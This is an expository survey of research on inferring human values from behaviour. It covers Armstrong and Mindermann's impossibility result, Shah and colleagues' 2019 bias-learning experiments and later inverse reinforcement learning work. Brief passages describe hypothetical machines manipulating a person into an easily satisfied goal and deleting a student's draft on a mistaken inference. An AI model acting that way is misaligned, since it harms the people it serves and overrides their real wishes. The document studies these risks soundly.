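In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved for a closely related problem that no course of action, however cautious, is guaranteed to turn out fairly well whichever reward function is right. Their machine receives a reward signal that may be wrong in any way. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating human behaviour as the corrupted signal.

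The theorem is about regret, the reward a machine loses by not following the best policy for the true reward function. Let M be the highest total that any policy could earn under some reward function, and m the lowest. If the machine's policy earns G, its regret is M − G. If the sign of every reward is reversed, the best possible total becomes −m and the machine earns −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets sum to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Since M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy, the machine can't guarantee a regret below half of the maximum.

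Suppose a machine decides on each of ten evenings whether to lock up the smoker's cigarettes. It scores 1 for each evening it does what he really wants and 0 otherwise. Locking them up every evening loses nothing if he wants to quit, but loses 10 points if he wants to smoke. Locking them up on five evenings loses 5 points either way, which is the smallest worst-case loss any plan can achieve.

A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper saw little new in this step, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem. The reviewer thought the argument about simplicity was the important contribution. No-free-lunch theorems like this one are common in machine learning, and researchers usually get around them by assuming that simple hypotheses are more probable.

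### Why the simplest explanation may be a bad one

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million nines have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly all of them.

The length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account of the smoker and every other account takes pages. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations take very little code. These include applying a planner to a reward function, turning a policy into the planner that always returns it, and negating a planner and a reward. They call a language c-reasonable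 if converting a compatible pair into any of the degenerate pairs, or into its own negative, adds at most c to its complexity. The mathematics does not set the value of c, so a language counts as reasonable if c seems intuitively low enough.

The proof that degenerate pairs are simple starts from the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy. A little more code turns the policy into any degenerate pair, so each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair. If the simplest pair for the smoker took 1,000,000 bits and c were 100, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,100 bits.

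Negating both the planner p and the reward function R gives another simple pair. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the negated pair also fits the policy, and its complexity is within c of the original's. Negating the sensible account of the smoker gives one in which he wants to go on smoking but tends to act against his own wishes. He sabotages himself by throwing the cigarettes away each morning, but the sabotage fails each evening.

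Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Counting running time as well as length might penalise the greedy planner, which works out the person's policy again for every action it compares, but not the indifferent planner. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the greedy planner can avoid this repetition if it can read the reward function's code and run the policy inside it once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone would still allow the zero reward, and limiting the planner's alone would still allow the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all the degenerate pairs above, but not mixtures of them, such as an account in which the smoker is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

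### The claim that remains a conjecture

The proof shows that degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible, but it doesn't show that the sensible pair is much more complex. The proof would still be valid if the sensible pair were the simplest of all. Each degenerate pair would then consist of the sensible pair plus a little extra code, and an observer who chose the shortest program would correctly choose the sensible pair.

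Small differences in length can also matter more than they seem to. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. Simplicity is a good reason not to add a pair of cancelling minus signs to a theory in physics. A reviewer of an earlier draft by Armstrong and Mindermann complained that the constant in their theorems could be large and asked for an upper limit on it.

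Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the further claim that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest one. They state this as a conjecture in the published paper, and point out that a sensible account of human behaviour has to contain a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for every product and every person.

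That shows the sensible account is long, but the policy is long too, since it includes all of these purchases. The shortest description of those purchases might state what people want and how irrelevant numbers distort their offers. The sensible pair supports the conjecture only if it contains information that the policy lacks.

The best candidate is information about which actions are mistakes. From any pair, an observer can calculate how far a person's behaviour falls short of the best available. For the indifferent and greedy pairs the shortfall is always 0, and for the anti-greedy pair it is 1 at every step. For the sensible pair it varies in a complicated pattern, large for some actions and 0 for others. If a short program could extract this pattern from the policy, the sensible pair would need little extra information.

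Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that such a program exists, because people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding one. They also note that judgments of rationality differ between cultures and individuals. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. This is reasonable evidence for the conjecture, although people also disagree about questions that turn out to have simple answers.

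### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Watching people can't supply them. The paper compares this to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. It also expresses the point in terms of probability. The likelihood of a policy is an average over planners, weighted by the probability of each:

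P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Without a prior over planners, P(p), the likelihood has no definite value, so Bayes' rule can't be applied. Ramachandran and Amir had put the whole prior on one Boltzmann planner, while Evans and colleagues had divided theirs among a few kinds of discounter. Christiano had made a similar point informally before the proof, and Shah and colleagues later looked for weaker assumptions that might still be enough to infer values.

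IRL researchers already knew that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, but the ambiguity they had studied is less serious. Some of it is harmless, because changes such as doubling every reward don't affect what anyone prefers. Observers can reduce the rest by watching the same person in more environments. If a diner who plans perfectly chooses a café over a donut shop at the same distance, the observer learns only that she prefers the café. If the observer then moves the café further away, one street at a time, the point at which she switches shows how much extra walking the café is worth to her. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier proof that combining environments also narrows down the reward function of a certain kind of noisy planner.

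This method depends on knowing how the diner plans. If the observer doesn't know, her choices across all the layouts are just a larger policy, and some planner that ignores the reward function it is given will produce that policy too. She might switch to donuts because the café isn't worth walking another street to her, or because her resolve fails on long walks.

The observer may also know only part of how the planner works. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers several experts who share a reward function but discount the future at different, unknown rates. In the test problems designed for the paper, a reward function could reproduce the experts' behaviour only with the true discount factors. But in a toy problem with only two experts, every combination of discount factors fitted the behaviour, each with its own reward function. About 40% of these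 reward functions led to large errors on new tasks.

### Do people already share the assumptions?

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. The smoker's friends, for example, all think he wants to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation.

The smoker has told his friends that he wants to quit, but talking is also an action, so what he says is already part of his policy. Under the greedy account, he says it because he enjoys telling people he wants to quit. His words are evidence of what he wants only if people usually say what they want. This is a normative assumption, but almost everyone would accept it.

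If people share the necessary assumptions, a machine could learn them from human judgments about who wants what. This is a good reply to the claim that the theorem shows machines can never learn values. But the machine would also copy the mistakes in those judgments, and where judgments conflict, somebody would have to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even a person's assessment of their own values can change with the order in which questions are asked.

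### Evidence about the mind

The theorem is about an observer who sees only the policy, but psychologists can also investigate how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of a poker player to illustrate how this could help. She holds a very strong hand and calls her opponent's bet, which is consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions. She might want his money and have calculated from the cards that she is probably winning, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win and have guessed from his confident play that he has the better hand.

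If she were a computer program, reading the code could settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from her opponent's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that, and nobody has labelled the variables in a brain. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

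Psychologists usually work with less direct evidence. They might find that the smoker turns down cigarettes when he chooses for next week but accepts them when he chooses for tonight. This evidence is also behaviour, so the degenerate accounts can fit it too. It supports hyperbolic discounting only for an observer who already thinks that people have goals and pursue them imperfectly. That modest assumption lets psychologists rule out many planners, but it doesn't establish which of the smoker's two choices expresses his values.

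Later proofs show how much an observer can learn from particular assumptions about the planner. None of them is a direct reply to Armstrong and Mindermann:

- *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example in which a person can't tell two states apart. If the observer knows how she forms beliefs about them, and she compares sequences of events by the Boltzmann rule, her comparisons still determine her values up to an added constant.
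- *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that an observer who assumes only that a learner has "no regret" in the long run can find out which action is best for her, but no method can guarantee to learn how much better it is. If the observer assumes that her choices approach the Boltzmann rule, it can also limit its error about the rewards themselves.
- *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce the same records but call for different actions. A method that relies on the records has the same chance of recommending a given action in both worlds, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half of the time. More records of the same kind don't help, but reliable statements of preference, experiments or justified limits on the possibilities can.

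### Informed priors

The bound on regret is a worst-case result, and the cases it covers include some reward functions that nobody believes. The proof requires the opposite of every reward function to be possible too. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar bound and states explicitly that the set of possible reward functions has to be large enough. The argument about simplicity is also limited because, as Skalse and Abate note, it applies to a learner biased towards a planner and reward that are jointly simple, rather than towards planners that are psychologically plausible.

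A machine with an informed prior can therefore do much better than the theorem suggests. If it is 95% sure that the smoker wants to quit, locking up his cigarettes on all ten evenings has an expected regret of only 0.5. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because an informed prior over planners and rewards is itself a normative assumption.

The machine could never correct a mistake in that 95%. In most Bayesian inference, enough data will overcome a poor prior, but here the competing accounts make the same predictions, so each observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves the odds unchanged. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful, so nobody needs to know which is right. With preferences the choice does matter, because two accounts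 that predict the same smoking can imply opposite actions for the machine.

Improbable reward functions can also matter if a machine can change people's behaviour. Suppose it could manipulate someone into pursuing a goal that is very easy to satisfy, but assigns a very low probability to that goal being what he really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that manipulating him can still have the higher expected reward, if the new goal is easy enough to satisfy and pursuing it does little harm to his original one.

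Skalse and Abate studied how much better assumptions about rewards help when the planner's form is already fixed. If several reward functions produce the same behaviour, the observer can at most halve the largest possible error by choosing one in the middle. Most of their negative results still held when they made assumptions about the true reward function. Every reward function had a counterpart that was indistinguishable from it in the original environment but implied very different behaviour in a changed one, so excluding a few strange cases wasn't enough to make an inferred reward function reliable there. But these are also worst-case results, and they don't show how an informed prior would perform on average.

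Armstrong and Mindermann called their result "no reason for despair". They hoped that an observer who made a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward could infer the rest from enough data, and they left identifying those assumptions to later work.

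## The 2019 attempt to learn biases and rewards together

In a June 2019 paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, Shah and colleagues tested two sets of minimal assumptions about how the demonstrator plans. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, including its mistakes, and used the network to infer the demonstrator's reward function. In principle, this method could learn a bias that nobody had specified in advance.

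They didn't want to choose a bias by hand because a wrong choice can do harm. In their example, the graduate student misses her deadline because of the planning fallacy, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night for its own sake. A machine acting on that conclusion could delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

### What the observer has to assume

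Shah and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans similar tasks in the same way. In a 2020 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Shah said he couldn't define "the same" formally, because a planner that follows one rule in one room and an unrelated rule in the next is technically still a single planner. In practice, he used one network for every task and relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions. This is a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb in different parts of their lives. The smoker, for example, might plan his working day well but his evenings badly.

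Even if the observer assumes that the demonstrator plans consistently across tasks, it can't rule out that he is self-defeating and wants the opposite of what he seems to want. To rule this out, it must also either assume that he is close to optimal or already know his reward function in some of the tasks.

Outside a simulation, it is hard to know what someone's rewards are. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. If someone would rather win than not, expected utility theory implies that two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to her as one, which isn't generally true of money. This method could work in a laboratory, but it wouldn't show how the smoker plans when he has a craving.

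### A planner that gradients can train

The network imitates value iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the best policy in an MDP. Value iteration starts with a rough value for every state and improves the values in rounds:

new V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of state s, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the states s′ that action a might lead to. Suppose a walker earns 10 for arriving at a café, where her walk ends, and γ is 0.9. If all values start at zero, the café's value spreads outwards by one square per round. The squares next to the café have a value of 10 after one round, those two steps away reach 9 after two, and those three steps away reach 8.1 after three.

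Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, noticed that each round of value iteration uses the same operations as an image-recognition network. A convolution computes a weighted sum over each square's neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the grid. These weights correspond to the transition probabilities multiplied by the discount factor. With one set of weights per action, the convolution gives a value for each action, and the network keeps the highest. Repeating this K times carries out K rounds.

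Every step is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any weight or reward would alter the predicted actions. Gradient descent uses this to adjust the weights and rewards a little at a time until the predictions fit the observed actions.

The weights can then encode a bias. If a move succeeds 80% of the time but the weights put its chance at 95%, the network plans like an overconfident person. Weights that discount distant rewards too heavily produce short-sighted plans. Shah thought his networks couldn't compute the biases exactly but could come very close. However, the network learns a single inaccurate model of movement and applies it to every grid, so it is poorly suited to representing a diner who is wrong about whether one particular noodle shop is open.

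### The two algorithms

Both algorithms train the planner and infer rewards. To train the planner, the computer holds the rewards fixed and changes the network's weights until its predicted policies match the demonstrator's. To infer rewards, it holds the weights fixed and changes the rewards. The penalty for a mismatch is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the demonstrator's action, which is 0.7 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth.

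The known-rewards algorithm has two steps:

1. Train the planner on the tasks whose rewards the observer knows.
2. Freeze the planner and infer the rewards in the remaining tasks.

The near-optimality algorithm needs no known rewards from the demonstrator:

1. Generate random tasks and rewards, and compute what an optimal agent would do.
2. Train the planner to imitate this agent.
3. Freeze the planner and make a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards.
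4. Adjust the planner and the rewards together until they fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

The method builds in the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal only by starting training with an optimal planner. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so the planner will probably pick up some biases without becoming self-defeating. Filan objected that the strength of the assumption then depends on the length of training and the size of the steps. He suggested penalising the network for moving away from the optimal weights. Shah agreed that this seemed better, and said he had used the starting point because it was the first approach he thought of and it seemed to work.

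### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. They simulated six demonstrators. One was optimal, and two were the Naive and Sophisticated hyperbolic discounters of Evans and colleagues. A myopic demonstrator planned only a short way ahead, an overconfident one overestimated the chance that a move would go as intended, and an underconfident one underestimated it. Each also had a noisy version that chose its actions by the Boltzmann rule.

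The observer received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. The known-rewards algorithm used 7,000 of them to learn the planner and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The near-optimality algorithm received no rewards for any of the 8,000, but first trained on 7,000 policies from a simulated optimal agent. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers had an optimal planner pursue it and measured how much of the attainable true reward the planner collected. They averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds.

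For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then inferred rewards without adapting the network to the demonstrator. Because every method had the same imperfect network, the comparison isolated the effect of learning the planner. The table groups the scores from the paper's appendix by whether the demonstrator was noisy.

| Demonstrators | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Known rewards | Near-optimality |
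| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six without noise | 86.6% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| Six with noise | 47.4% | 84.8% | 92.5% | 85.8% |
| All twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

Both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions on average. But the near-optimality algorithm leads mostly because assuming optimality does badly when the demonstrator is noisy, and assuming Boltzmann rationality does badly when the demonstrator isn't. An observer who knew only whether to expect noise, and chose between the fixed assumptions on that basis, would have come within about one percentage point of the algorithm in each group. Its lead is therefore little evidence that it learned anything useful about systematic bias.

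The known-rewards algorithm offers better evidence. It scored 98.5% on the noisy Naive demonstrator and 98.8% on the noisy Sophisticated one, while the Boltzmann assumption scored 77.3% and 74.5%. But it did worse than the Boltzmann assumption on the noisy overconfident demonstrator. Shah told AXRP that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. Excluding the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, the known-rewards algorithm averaged slightly less than the near-optimality one across the remaining ten demonstrators. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because it does not use the fact that most of the demonstrators were close to optimal.

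The grids were also a mild test of bias. Without noise, an observer that assumed optimality did about as well on the Naive and Sophisticated demonstrators (86.4% and 87.5%) as on the optimal one (87.3%). Shah explained that the score depended mainly on finding the square with the highest reward. A biased demonstrator that eventually reaches that square reveals where it is, and these observers could see what the demonstrator would do from every square on the grid. The smoker's behaviour on the evenings when he smokes does not reveal his goal in this way.

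### Accurate predictions from a useless reward function

Shah and colleagues also ran the near-optimality algorithm without its first three steps, training the planner and the rewards together from scratch. Maximising the resulting reward functions earned 2.6% of the attainable reward. Maximising a random reward function would earn about the same, since the positive and negative rewards roughly balanced.

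Yet the version trained from scratch best predicted what the demonstrators would do. The researchers kept each grid's rewards, moved its walls and asked each method to predict the demonstrator's actions on the new layout. Training from scratch correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the full near-optimality algorithm. It was the most accurate method for all twelve demonstrators, averaging about 69% against 61%.

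A planner and a reward function that are trained together only have to predict behaviour as a pair. If the planner learns to seek low values, for example, the pair can predict behaviour accurately even when the reward function assigns low values to the best squares. An optimal planner given the same reward function will head for the worst squares. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that this could happen, and here it happened in ordinary training. An engineer without access to the true rewards who chose the method with the most accurate predictions would have chosen the one with the worthless reward function.

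### Was the benefit "dwarfed"?

Shah and colleagues write in the abstract that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from using an approximate network instead of an exact planner. They measured this loss by replacing the network with an exact planner and inferring the rewards of the optimal demonstrator. The score rose to 98.1%, from 86.9% with the known-rewards algorithm and 86.2% with the near-optimality one.

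The last figure seems to be a mistake. In the appendix, 86.2% is the score for a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turn, while the near-optimality algorithm as described in the paper scored 88.5%. Using 88.5% reduces the loss from about 12 points to about 10.

A bigger problem is that the demonstrator is optimal. He has no bias to learn, and the exact planner's assumption about him is correct. Learning the planner can't help, so any error in the network puts the learned planner at a disadvantage.

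The exact planner averaged 71.9% over all twelve demonstrators, well below both learning algorithms. It averaged 95.8% on the six without noise, even though five of them were biased. This supports the abstract's claim, because an exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption beat a learned one by about nine points. On the six noisy demonstrators, however, the exact planner averaged 48.1%, and it scored only 8.7% on two of them.

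The 2019 experiment left out an obvious comparison with an exact planner that allows for noise. Shah thought an observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would do better without the network, and he may well be right, but the experiment doesn't show it. Lawrence Chan and colleagues later compared rewards inferred with exact models of each bias.

Part of the loss probably came from the small number of rounds the network ran. Tamar and colleagues chose the number of rounds in proportion to the size of the grid, so that information about the goal could reach every square. The 2019 network ran ten rounds on a grid where opposite corners are at least 26 steps apart, and Shah believed this was too few to represent optimal planning. Researchers have since built much deeper versions, and *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024)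 reports solving mazes of 100 by 100 squares. A network that plans well over long distances removes one source of error from reward inference, but the observer still needs some way to tell a bias from a preference.

By the time of the AXRP interview, Shah had lost much of his enthusiasm for the project. He had started it believing that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function, so the task was to give it the right one. He no longer believed this, and said he was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning advanced AI. He had also come to like the Boltzmann rule more, since it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher probability, though he accepted that it still goes wrong when people make systematic mistakes.

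### Learning rewards without learning a planner

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of data as the known-rewards algorithm, but leave out the planner. They train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. On the 2019 grids, this method scored close to the maximum and matched or beat the known-rewards algorithm for every type of demonstrator. They suspect that it benefits from not having to approximate the demonstrator's planning and then invert the approximation. If so, much of the loss in 2019 came from the value iteration network rather than from the attempt to learn from data.

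The method can also work when the behaviour is nothing like an attempt to reach the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a destination, but the demonstrations showed an arm only reaching towards the destination. A robot trained on the inferred rewards brought the object 82% of the way to its goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress. In another test, the demonstrator consistently reached for the wrong place, and the network learned to correct for the error because its training examples had included the right answers.

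Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred rewards approach the best estimate possible from the behaviour. The guarantee requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples. People who change their habits would break this condition. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* similarly criticises several earlier methods for assuming that a person's policy stays fixed.

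The more serious limitation is the need for labels. In the main robot experiments, the network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states marked with their true reward. The simulator supplied these rewards automatically. To use the method on the smoker, researchers would need many smokers whose real wishes they already knew. If half of those who smoke every evening want to quit and half don't, the network can only return an average of the two. The labels play the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, and someone has to choose them.

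### Partly learned planners and real people

Other researchers fix the planner's form and learn only a few numbers within it. Schwarzer and colleagues list several studies, including the one on Lunar Lander, in which researchers watched people perform tasks with known rewards and estimated how noisy those people's choices were or what they believed about the task. This requires far less data than learning a whole planner, but the observer will miss any bias that the fixed form leaves out.

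*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to attention. It models a driver who plans using only some of the objects on the road. She tends to notice objects that matter for her plan, but she may also habitually notice or ignore certain kinds of object, such as ice. The observer knows her reward function and estimates the strength of each habit from her driving.

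In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers on small grids, the observer could estimate a habit of ignoring traffic cones more accurately than a habit of ignoring parked cars. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a cone, and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the journey. With so much to lose, drivers tended to notice parked cars whatever their habits, so a habit of ignoring them showed less in their behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues also applied the method to real road scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company, but the drivers were again simulated.

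In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method infers both a reward function and how far ahead people plan, which can vary from moment to moment. It trains several policies on the same reward function. For the road crossing, these policies add up rewards over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and use a learned estimate of the rewards after that. Another network then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

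The method predicted 64.7% of people's actions at the road crossing and 71.8% on the highway in episodes that weren't used to fit it. A standard method that didn't assume limited foresight predicted 54.9% and 62.9%. Measures based on the inferred planning depth also correlated with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsiveness, which is some evidence that the depth reflects a real trait.

These are large gains in prediction, but Kim and colleagues report that the reward function they inferred was consistent with the one the standard method learned. A better model of how people plan seems to have changed the predictions of their behaviour much more than the estimate of what they wanted. We can't tell from the gain in accuracy which reward function is right, because the most accurate predictor in the 2019 experiments had learned a worthless one.

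## The 2018–2019 judgment on ambitious value learning

Shah had lost most of his hope for ambitious value learning before he published the 2019 experiments on learning biases. He gave his reasons in *Value Learning*, a sequence of essays he completed in February 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The first part combines his essays with older ones by others into an argument about whether a machine could learn a utility function for human values from behaviour. (A utility function plays the same role here as a reward function.) *Ambitious Value Learning* (2019), a University of Cambridge notice for a reading group that discussed the essays that month, calls this approach the "traditional" AI safety research agenda.

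### The problem without its practical difficulties

Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) assumes that the machine has unlimited computing power and data. Researchers may even put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of how he got there, and record what he does. If the method fails under these conditions, faster computers and more observation would not fix the problem.

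Christiano had posed almost the same problem in 2015. In his version, the machine has a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what that person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it leaves out the work of collecting data and computing with it, but he still considered it wide open.

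The table already predicts the person perfectly, so greater accuracy can't help identify his mistakes. Shah adds that copying people wouldn't be enough, because if safe systems can't do better than humans, companies will have an economic incentive to use unsafe ones that can.

Christiano thought cognitive science might supply the missing account of mistakes, but was more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. Human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If anyone found a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he expected it to be something like "reproductive success", which is not what people hope a machine will pursue for them.

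He also doubted that a model of how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be easier to write than a complete model of their behaviour. He gave little argument for this. A partial account of human error can be short. Hyperbolic discounting, for example, has a single parameter and explains a good deal of procrastination. But it is hard to know whether the errors a partial account leaves out are harmless.

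He made an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple error model is about right. He didn't expect this to hold for designing a city or running a company.

### What else an observer can get wrong

A researcher could choose the best error model available and hope that the inferred values are roughly right. Steinhardt and Evans described the risks of doing so in their 2017 essay, which Shah included in the sequence. They pointed out that an observer can misjudge more than a person's rationality.

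An observer can be wrong about which actions were available to someone. If it thinks he could have done something that he couldn't, it may infer that he strongly prefers not to do it. For example, a smoker may never buy nicotine patches because his local pharmacy doesn't stock them. Ordinary records of behaviour make this kind of error more likely, because they aren't already divided into states and actions. A film of two pilots flying a plane often jumps forward in time, and an action may be as slight as a nod to the co-pilot. Someone has to decide what each pilot did before a program can infer why he did it.

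An observer can also be wrong about what a person knows. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a woman who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. She may believe it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want its side effects. A model that allows for false beliefs about the drug covers only one of these explanations.

Long-term plans are hard to infer from the data companies usually have, which are short records of many people rather than a long record of each one. Steinhardt and Evans compare these records to opinion polls. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech, perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6% did while 4% switched away. Similarly, if a fifth of a town's smokers abstain on any given day, that fifth may have quit for good, or all the smokers may keep trying to quit and failing.

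Facebook and Google have long records of individuals, but these mainly cover what people do online. The records might show a student reading course notes every evening but miss the exam she passed and the internship she got as a result. An observer could conclude from them that she reads the notes for pleasure.

This sort of mistake also leads to bad predictions in new situations. The observer who wrongly concludes from 99 days of boring tasks that the person enjoys them will expect her to continue even when a short cut to her goal appears. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function. Predicting whether she will take the short cut is a natural example.

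Even predictions about hypothetical situations can fail to separate a person's values from his behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health risks, or believe that he would start again whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour accurately in real situations and in a wide range of imagined ones. People may still reject the theory because they know something about addiction, but Steinhardt and Evans doubted that anyone could easily express this knowledge as a formal assumption. They concluded that standard IRL algorithms wouldn't find a person's true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations.

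### The options Shah left open

Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) concludes that any specific model of human mistakes would be wrong, because people are too complicated. Richer models of rationality would reduce the error without removing it, and a powerful machine might act on whatever error remained. But Shah didn't rule out finding a good enough utility function, and he listed several lines of research that might lead to one.

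Researchers could keep building or learning models of human mistakes and hope the remaining errors were tolerable. They could study the structure of the brain's planning. Or they could give the machine some assumptions people use to understand one another, such as that what a person says he wants should mostly agree with what he does. Shah knew of no work on what a machine should do when speech and action conflict, as when a smoker says he wants to quit but keeps smoking.

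Another option is to make the machine pursue its utility function less hard. A "quantilizer" ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent. Suppose it draws on 1,000 plans of the kind people normally make, and one of them is a disaster that the utility function wrongly scores highest. A machine that maximises expected utility will choose that plan. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it. But when the utility function is right, the quantilizer usually misses the best plan.

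Shah argued that uncertainty about the utility function doesn't solve the problem. Once a machine has learned everything it can, it will still maximise a single function, the weighted average of the candidates. If the model of human mistakes was wrong, the average will be wrong too. Uncertainty can be useful in other ways, such as making the machine ask questions while it has something left to learn.

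### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Armstrong, who had co-written the proof that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to determine a person's values, chose to study how people think. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the right assumptions and the machine makes most of the inferences.

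Armstrong started from partial preferences, which are comparisons within a person's own mental model of two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Two people can behave identically while having different mental models, so partial preferences provide information that behaviour doesn't. He accepted that treating them as the basis of someone's values is itself a normative assumption.

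A researcher finds partial preferences that a person isn't currently thinking about by asking short hypothetical questions, which are less likely than a long discussion to change the person's mind. The machine estimates the strength of each preference, extends it to unfamiliar situations and adds the results together. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, can change how much weight each preference gets. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic reply, describes the procedure as working from the highest level down and updating itself after each level.

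Suppose the smoker's desire for a cigarette has a weight of 6 and his desire to be healthy has a weight of 4. These weights alone favour smoking. But he also wishes that cravings had less control over him. If this meta-preference halves the weight of the craving, health outweighs smoking by 4 to 3. If it reduces the craving by only a quarter, smoking still outweighs health by 4.5 to 4.

Armstrong hoped that such details wouldn't matter much, because a strong general preference, such as not wanting everyone to be killed, would steer the result away from disaster. He wanted an adequate utility function rather than an elegant one. He put the chance of reaching safe AI this way at 10% or a little more, and was 95% confident that some of the ideas would help other approaches.

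In the online discussion, one reader said that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any. A machine would therefore have to solve a difficult philosophical problem before it could extend his preference to every possible world. Armstrong replied that this problem belonged to an earlier stage, in which the machine works out what a person's concepts refer to. That left much of the difficulty of learning values in the earlier stage, which he agreed standard machine learning couldn't yet handle.

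### Biases as a good use of limited thought

Cognitive scientists were developing another possible source of assumptions about the planner. In 2015 Thomas Griffiths, Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman (a co-author of the paper on Alice and Beth) proposed what became known as resource-rational analysis. It explains many apparent errors as the best a mind can do when thinking takes time and effort. The researcher specifies a task, the computations a mind could perform and the time and effort each requires, then works out the most efficient strategy and compares it with what people do.

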